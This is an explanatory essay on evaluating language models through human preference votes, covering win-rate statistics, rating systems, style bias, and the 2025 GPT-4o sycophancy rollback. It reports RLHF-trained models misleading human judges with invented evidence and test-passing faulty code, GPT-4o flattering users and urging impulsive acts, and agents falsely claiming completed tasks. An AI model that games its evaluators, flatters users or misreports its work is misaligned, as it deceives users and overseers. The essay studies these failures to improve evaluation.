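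Another method is to draw users at random, allowing repeats and keeping each user's prompts together, then recalculate the win rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the win rate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because it asks each one in several paraphrases. It also cites Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the same were true of the GPT-4 comparison, the interval would be between ± 2.1 and ± 3.1 points. GPT-4 would still be far ahead, but a model with a 52% win rate might not be ahead.

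### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a new model would win 52% of comparisons over the whole pool. A test has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting this lead, meaning that its 95% interval excludes 50%. The number of independent comparisons required is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Detecting a win rate of 52%, which is a lead of d = 0.02 over 50%, requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 4,900 comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 sets the power (the chance of detecting the lead) at 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the win rate is close to 50%.

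| True win rate | Independent comparisons | Comparisons with ten per user and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 37,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,300 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,500 |
| 60% | 200 | 370 |

Detecting a lead half as large requires four times as many comparisons. A test with 1,000 independent comparisons can reliably detect a lead of about 4.4 points, so it is suitable for testing a large improvement but not a small update to an existing model.

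Small tests can also exaggerate a model's lead. With 200 comparisons, the measured win rate has to be about 57% before its interval excludes 50%. If the true win rate is 52%, any significant result in the new model's favor will overstate its lead at least threefold. If a developer runs many small tests and publishes only the significant ones, most of the published leads will be exaggerated.

Breaking a win rate down by task creates a similar problem. If two models are equally good at ten tasks and the developer tests each separately, there is a 40% chance that at least one task will show a significant difference. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equal. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies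 this correction to every comparison in a set, including those the developer might prefer not to report. It also calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

### How often labellers agree

More prompts make the interval narrower, but they don't make the individual verdicts more reliable. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out labellers 77.3 ± 1.3%, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two responses at random. The disagreement wasn't necessarily due to carelessness, since Ouyang and colleagues point out that the researchers on an earlier text summarisation project agreed with each other only 73 ± 4% of the time.

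Because most InstructGPT comparisons had just one labeller, nobody can tell whether someone else would have made the same choice.

People don't always agree with themselves either. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were consistent on 68% of pairs overall, with 73.9% consistency where they had first rated one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had rated it "slightly better". With only 75 pairs, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. The participants were judging responses to their own prompts, so the inconsistency can't come from guessing what a stranger wanted.

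In the study by Subasic and colleagues, all five judges agreed on about 25% of items. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33 across pairs of judges, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges rated how well a model's reply matched a human-written one, partly on a five-point scale, so these agreement figures aren't comparable with InstructGPT's. Agreement is also much harder to reach among five people than between two. If each of five labellers independently picked the better response 84% of the time, all five would agree on only 42% of response pairs.

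### Correcting for labellers' mistakes

An agreement rate can give a rough idea of how much labellers' mistakes have reduced a win rate. Suppose every pair contains a better response, and each labeller independently picks it with probability a. Two labellers agree when they are both right or both wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.726

This gives a = 0.836, so each labeller is right 83.6% of the time. Now let p be the share of prompts on which GPT-4's response really is better. GPT-4 wins a vote when its response is better and the labeller is right, or when it is worse and the labeller is wrong:

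0.702 = p × 0.836 + (1 − p) × 0.164

Solving for p gives about 80%, so random mistakes would have reduced GPT-4's lead over an even split from 30 percentage points to 20. If labellers agreed 77.3% of the time, as the held-out group did, p would be about 77%.

The number of labellers per prompt also affects the win rate. If three such labellers judged every pair, their majority vote would be right 93% of the time, and GPT-4's win rate would be about 76% with the same responses. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many labellers judged each prompt, so a reader can't tell how much majority voting might already have closed the gap between 70.2% and 80%.

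The correction depends on several assumptions:

- One response in every pair is better, so there are no real ties.
- Labellers are equally accurate on every pair.
- They make their mistakes independently.
- Their mistakes are as likely to hurt one model as the other.
- The people who judged GPT-4 agreed as often as InstructGPT's labellers did a year earlier, on other prompts and other models.

Equal accuracy on every pair is especially doubtful, because some items are harder than others. In Subasic and colleagues' data, a model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human verdict 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but 80% when three or four did.

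The GPT-4 figures would fit equally well with an extreme alternative, in which labellers never make a mistake when there is a real difference and toss a coin when there isn't. A 72.6% agreement rate would then mean that 54.8% of pairs were ties, and a 70.2% win rate would mean that GPT-4's response was better on 42.8% of prompts and worse on 2.4%. The win rate would need no correction, because it would already count each tie as half a win. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, so the 80% shows how much labellers' mistakes could matter but shouldn't replace the published result.

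Mistakes that all labellers share don't show up at all, because the formula treats perfect agreement as perfect accuracy.

Random mistakes also make small leads harder to detect. With InstructGPT's level of agreement, a model that is truly better on 52% of prompts would win only 51.3% of votes, and the test would need about 10,900 comparisons instead of 4,900. Extra votes are usually more useful on new prompts than as second opinions. Using the GPT-4 figures, 3,000 votes would give an interval of ± 2.4 points for p with one labeller on each of 3,000 prompts, but ± 3.1 with three labellers on each of 1,000 prompts. The developer still needs a second labeller on a random few hundred of the prompts to measure its own agreement rate. Otherwise, it must use a rate from another study.

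### The choice of baseline

A model's win rate is higher against a weaker opponent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that GPT-4 had a win rate of 70.2% against GPT-3.5 RLHF and 61.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo RLHF. GPT-4 was the same model in both comparisons, and sampling error of about one percentage point can't explain the nine-point gap. The passage on user intent in the main text of the GPT-4 report gives only the higher figure.

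For someone already using GPT-3.5 Turbo, the relevant win rate was 61.1%. A developer should report win rates against the models its users would otherwise use, normally its own current product and at least one competitor. It can add an older model to show progress over time.

When there are several candidates, comparing each with a shared baseline takes fewer votes than comparing every pair. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 trained on answers written by labellers as the baseline, because it performed near the middle of the group. A very weak baseline would have lost to almost every model, making the better ones hard to tell apart.

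If the candidates answer the same prompts, the developer should compare their results prompt by prompt. Suppose one candidate beats the baseline on 60% of 2,000 prompts and another on 57%. Treating these as separate tests gives a difference of 3 ± 3.1 points, which could be chance. But both candidates tend to win on the prompts where the baseline did badly, so their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores gives 3 ± 2.2 points, which is significant with the same number of votes.

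### From win rates to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model combines results against different opponents by giving each model one number for its strength. If A and B have strengths a and b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The formula for comparing two language models is the same one that reward models use to compare two responses. A computer finds the model strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so Chatbot Arena fixes Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points and rates the other models relative to it.

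To turn a single win rate w into a gap on the Elo scale, multiply the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

GPT-4's 70.2% win rate against the other GPT-3.5 corresponds to a lead of 149 Elo points, and its 61.1% win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo corresponds to a lead of 78. The difference implies that GPT-3.5 Turbo should be about 70 points stronger than the other GPT-3.5 and should beat it on about 60% of prompts.

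A weak baseline is unhelpful because it makes the gap between strong candidates look small. If one candidate beats the baseline 95% of the time and another 96%, the rating model predicts that the second would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the first.

Published results for InstructGPT allow a small test of such predictions. InstructGPT beat the shared baseline 73.4% of the time. Two versions of GPT-3 trained on the public language-task collections FLAN and T0 beat it 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the model trained on FLAN on 87% of prompts and the one trained on T0 on 88%. When labellers compared the responses directly, InstructGPT won 78 ± 4% and 79 ± 4% of the time.

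Labellers' mistakes could explain the gap. If labellers are right only 83.6% of the time, no model can win more than 83.6% of votes. Correcting the three win rates for mistakes, applying the formula and then adding the mistakes back in gives a prediction of about 81% in both cases, which is within the intervals. Two comparisons aren't enough to confirm this, but they are a reason to be careful with ratings for models that haven't been compared directly.

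The Bradley–Terry model fails more seriously when models are good at different things. Suppose users send equal numbers of emails, coding problems and factual questions, and labellers rank three models like this:

| Task | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | A | B | C |
| Code | B | C | A |
| Facts | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two tasks out of three. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle. If every pair meets equally often, all three models get the same rating and the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every match, although one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. A developer can check for such problems by comparing a few predicted win rates with the results of direct comparisons and by calculating separate ratings for each task.

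### How few votes can change a ranking

Huang and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely rated models, removes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates all the ratings. The recalculation confirms any change the method finds, but the method may miss others.

| Human votes from | Votes removed to change the top model | Total votes | Share removed |
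|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. A surprising loss affects a rating more than an expected one. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its estimated strength nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would. Huang and colleagues showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, which judged that neither matched what a typical user would prefer.

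MT-bench was the most robust of the five. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the models are further apart. Using AI judges instead of people didn't consistently make the rankings more robust. With AI judges, removing nine of 49,938 votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, and removing 40 of 2,400 changed it on MT-bench.

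These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The Chatbot Arena result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, which a reader could miss in a list that ranks one first and the other second. Confidence intervals help only partly. In some rankings based on intervals, a model alone at the top lost that position after a small share of the votes was removed.

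Uninformative votes can also change models' rankings. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and others in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Removing votes affects a large lead between two models much less than a small one. Bringing GPT-4's win rate against GPT-3.5 down to 50% would require removing about 2,100 of its wins, or 40% of all the votes. For a model that won 520 of 1,000 comparisons, removing 40 wins would be enough.

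## Where preference and helpfulness come apart

Some of what sways labellers has little to do with whether a response helps the user, and using more prompts doesn't correct for it. In the extreme case, if every labeller voted for the longer response, a test on 5,000 prompts would produce a very precise win rate that measured only length. Real labellers do much better than that.

### Length, layout and tone

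On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's public model ranking, people chat with a model and occasionally see two anonymous replies to the same message. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and a reply 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The rest were presumably ties, since users could also call both replies good or both bad.

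Sometimes the longer reply is more helpful. If someone asks how to restart a boiler, the longer reply may include a safety check that the shorter one leaves out. But a user in a hurry may also take length as a sign of care and prefer the longer reply without reading to the end.

Voting sites try to separate the two by adjusting for style. The Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths, a and b. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena added a term for each difference in style:

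P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …)))

Here z₁ is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens gives a much larger z₁ for replies of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than for replies of 500 and 520 (0.02). The other z terms compare counts of headings, lists and bold passages in the same way. The fit estimates the g terms and the strengths together. If a model wins mostly when its replies are longer, the length term accounts for many of those wins, and the model's estimated strength is lower.

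Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS rescaled the differences between replies before fitting the model. If it used the standard deviation as the unit, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time.

The adjustment moved several models on Chatbot Arena, where closely matched models can share a rank:

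| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On Showdown, adjusting for length, layout and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

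Adjusting for length can mislead because longer answers are sometimes better. When LMSYS left length out of its model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long replies contain more lists and the coefficient picked up some of the effect of length. The model also leaves out quality, so the length coefficient can pick up some of its effect in the same way. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning problem step by step can make a reply both longer and better, and the adjustment treats that extra length the same as padding.

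Showdown users also favoured slower replies, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra thinking improved its replies too, the adjusted ranking understates the model's quality.

Style can also have value in itself. A textbook chapter published by Manning attributes the very high Chatbot Arena scores of Llama 3's chat models to their more entertaining personality, and argues that a model that is simply more fun provides real value. That is true for someone who wants a bedtime story, but less so for the tenant who asked for a shorter email and got a long one with bold headings.

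A randomised experiment could measure how much of the length effect is due to padding. The developer would have a model write padded versions of 500 responses without adding any facts, then choose at random which version labellers see. If padding alone raises the win rate from 50% to 54%, while ordinary responses of the same extra length win 60%, padding explains about four of the ten points. Without such an experiment, the developer should publish the win rate both with and without adjusting for length. The adjusted figure estimates the win rate if responses were equally long, but the responses users get differ in length.

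Comparisons by model judges also need to be adjusted for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which response a model judge would have chosen if both had been equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for length, which suggests that the model judge favored longer responses even more than people did.

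People also like cheerful replies. In 2025, Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, used a language model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They probably lost to very negative replies because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them. Adding tone and emoji to the adjustment lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. As with length, we can't tell from the votes alone whether the cheerful replies were also more useful.

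### Confident mistakes

A labeller can quickly see that a response is long or friendly, but finding a false statement takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts, mostly written by models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. False statements and misreported information from the prompt lowered it much less.

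In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, though they admit their marking was not strictly unbiased. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when a response sounded confident. They reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious responses were often shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

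A person's confidence is some evidence of knowledge, because most people hesitate over things they don't know, but a model can write confidently about anything. In the forceful email to the landlord, the claim that the tenant may stop paying rent is worded as confidently as the claim that the boiler is broken.

Training on human votes can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

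After RLHF, people approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, earlier judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

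People judging the output of one of the trained models were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Where the models' answers were wrong both before and after training, the share that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote.

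These judges assessed one output at a time. If they had instead compared the programs in pairs, picked whichever they thought worked and split ties evenly, a 14.3-point rise in approval would have given the trained model a 57% win rate, even though it didn't write noticeably more programs that worked.

The experiment exaggerates some of the causes. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because their pilot had shown that people check programs in much the same way, so the training targeted a known weakness in how people check. The models also had only about seven billion parameters. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, though the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

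Newer evidence still suggests that people miss errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a language model with web access to check factual claims in responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT. People who checked the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify more of the real errors than people did. By this measure, the standard version of GPT-5 produced 44% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o. A developer can report such a figure beside the win rate because both come from the same kind of prompts.

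Replacing the labellers with a model that gives overall preferences would not solve the problem. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that model judges' preferences didn't correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction-following. OpenAI's checker had the narrower job of looking up one claim at a time.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, but agreement alone isn't sycophantic. If the tenant writes "he has to fix the boiler, doesn't he?", the agreeable answer is probably also true. But if she writes "so I can stop paying rent, can't I?", agreeing could get her evicted.

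Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they studied in 2023. One popular explanation is that people vote for responses that agree with them, and training then reinforces agreement. The part of the study with human judges provides little evidence about how people vote on ordinary responses because, as Wen and colleagues point out, it used responses from a model that Sharma's team had told to deceive people.

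*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on three collections of human votes. A language model identified the claims users had made, judged whether each was valid, and scored how much each response agreed with it. On 299 test examples, the model's judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgment of three researchers 92% of the time.

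| Source of the votes | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Wins for the more agreeable response, equal pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, partly because the two responses often agreed with the user equally. Much of that preference came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the theory that people simply reward flattery.

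When users made an unjustified claim about morality or a personal relationship, those on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, participants preferred the less agreeable response slightly more often, by 2.3 points. On Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was about twice as strong when the stakes were high.

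Part of the difference may arise because visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, so they can easily miss when a response endorses a mistake they made. The prompts and instructions also differed.

Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. A comparison on prompts without this context would miss the effect, so a developer that gives models a user's history should also test them with it.

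### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

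Before the model's launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed prompts to measure things like maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update. They preferred its responses and were more likely to return every day, according to four employees cited in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

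The third kind of evidence came from expert testers, who talked to the model to see how it behaved. Some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, experts warned OpenAI about the model, and it launched anyway because the numbers were good.

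OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained about ChatGPT's praise. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday.

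The trial users liked a model that other people soon found unbearable. The two groups may have been different kinds of people, since those who complain online aren't a random sample. Praise that is pleasant once may also become grating by the twentieth time, which a choice between two single responses can't reveal. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the second possibility, attributing the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But the trial users also came back more often, so measuring usage doesn't necessarily catch the problem either.

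Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also trained GPT-5 to score lower on sycophancy. On fixed conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version, but this drop is weak evidence if the same scoring method guided the training. Early tests on real traffic are more useful evidence. In those tests, sycophancy was 69% lower in responses to free users and 75% lower in responses to paying users.

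Some users then complained that GPT-5 was colder. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer under that pressure has a reason to trust whichever test favours the friendlier model.

### Preference and task success

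The response people prefer is often the more helpful one. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and InstructGPT also made up details about half as often. People are also good at spotting a response that has plainly failed. When Hosking and colleagues included responses to the wrong prompt, crowdworkers rated them below the other response over 97% of the time.

Preference comparisons also reveal some differences in ability if the prompts are hard enough. On Showdown, versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the versions without it on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Only 12.4% of the site's prompts involved coding and 4.0% reasoning, so the benefit barely affected the overall ranking. Someone who wants a chat partner can reasonably ignore the difference, but an engineer who relied on that ranking might choose the wrong model.

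A developer can measure how often votes favour the response that works by including tasks whose results it can check. Suppose it finds 400 pairs of programs in which one works and the other doesn't, and labellers choose the working program in 360 of them. Their votes are then fairly good evidence about similar programs that the developer can't test. If they choose the working program in only 220, a model's 57% win rate on code could easily come from neat comments rather than working programs.

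Some effects of a response appear only after the user has rated it. A student stuck on a maths problem may rate a full solution above a hint that evening, but her rating doesn't show which would better help her solve problems alone the following week. A developer could test this by randomly assigning 1,000 students to a model that gives solutions or one that gives hints, recording their ratings, and later giving them all the same test. If the students given solutions rate their model higher but those given hints do better on the test, ratings are a poor guide to helpfulness in tutoring, though perhaps not in rewriting emails.

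### When losses cost more than wins

Even if every vote goes to the more helpful response, the model with more votes can be the less helpful one. Suppose a new model is better by one unit on 70% of prompts and worse by four units on the other 30%. It has a win rate of 70%, but its users lose half a unit per prompt on average:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

A model with win rate w breaks even when its average loss is w / (1 − w) times as large as its average win. That ratio is about 1.2 at a 55% win rate, 2.3 at 70%, and 9 at 90%. The harm from a false claim that gets a tenant evicted is easily nine times the benefit of a slightly better-worded email.

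Rating scales with "much better" and "slightly better" help a little to account for the stakes. But labellers judge how much better a response is from the two texts alone, and one false sentence in an otherwise excellent email may look like a small flaw. To account for the stakes properly, someone has to estimate how much each kind of error would harm the user. A developer could ask housing lawyers to score the harm from bad advice about rent, then check whether its preferred model still performs best if those scores are halved or doubled.

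An ordinary comparison can't detect very rare harms. OpenAI estimated, in an analysis described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same proportion of prompts came from these users, a test as large as the GPT-4 comparison would contain about four of their prompts. Failing on all four would lower a model's win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Developers need separate tests that deliberately collect such conversations.

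### The case for keeping preference tests

Most alternatives to preference comparisons cover much less of what people ask for. A fact-checker can confirm that the boiler email contains no false claims, but can't decide whether it sounds firm or rude. Tests with an answer key leave out most writing and advice. Although Hosking and colleagues criticize preference ratings, they found that overall ratings reflected six of the ten kinds of error they examined, and the other four were too rare in their sample to have much effect.

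Some of what looks like bias is a legitimate preference. People find a well-laid-out answer easier to use, and a discouraged user may need some warmth before she can take in a correction. A developer that corrected for all of this would replace its users' taste with its own.

User complaints helped to expose the problem with GPT-4o, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI should have ignored what users liked. OpenAI's mistake was to let immediate reactions from a small group outweigh everything else, including the doubts of people whose job was to notice such behaviour.

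### Repairs

The cheapest improvement is to give labellers more time. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit. A developer can send 200 random pairs to labellers with a search engine and five times the usual time, and compare the new verdicts with the original ones. If the new model's win rate drops from 60% to 52%, its lead depends on errors that hurried labellers don't catch.

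Asking labellers to judge accuracy separately from their overall preference helps less than one might expect. Hosking's crowdworkers reported more factual errors in responses that answered the wrong prompt, even though they were instructed to judge truth regardless of the prompt. They seem to have disliked the responses first and then found fault with them. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that scoring different qualities separately made model judges better at assessing accuracy but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgements.

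It is probably better for people other than the labellers to check the facts. One person, or a model, lists the factual claims in a response. Another person checks each claim, such as "tenants may withhold rent until the landlord completes repairs", without seeing the confident email it came from. The developer then reports how many responses contain a serious error and how often labellers preferred those responses.

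A list of claims won't reveal a bad manner or a harmful pattern of agreement, so some responses still need expert review. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025, and that the update cut responses falling short of its standards for conversations about distress by 65% to 80%. But experts can only help if their objections can affect the launch. The developer should decide before the test which findings would stop it, because "feels slightly off" is tempting to dismiss after a good win rate.

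Public voting sites have begun to add separate measures too. In October 2026, Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* an index for AI agents that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. People voting on finished work could easily miss all three.

Delayed ratings show how users' reactions change over time. The developer asks users which response they prefer, then asks the same people again a week later, when, for example, a tenant has sent the email a model helped her write and received a reply. If 58% prefer model A at first and 49% do later, A's responses make a better first impression than their results justify. Some people won't answer the second time, so both percentages should include only those who answered twice. For a trait like flattery, users also need to use one model for the whole week, because they can't tell from a single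 response how tiresome it becomes.

Finally, the developer can assign each user to a model at random and ask later whether the problem was solved. It needs two groups because the tenant can send only one email, so nobody can compare the results of both for her. Random assignment will make stubborn landlords about equally common in each group. This method takes many more people than a vote does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in solved problems from 50% to 55%, the developer needs answers from about 1,600 users per model. If one user in five replies, it has to ask 8,000 per model, and it should also check that the two groups were equally likely to reply.
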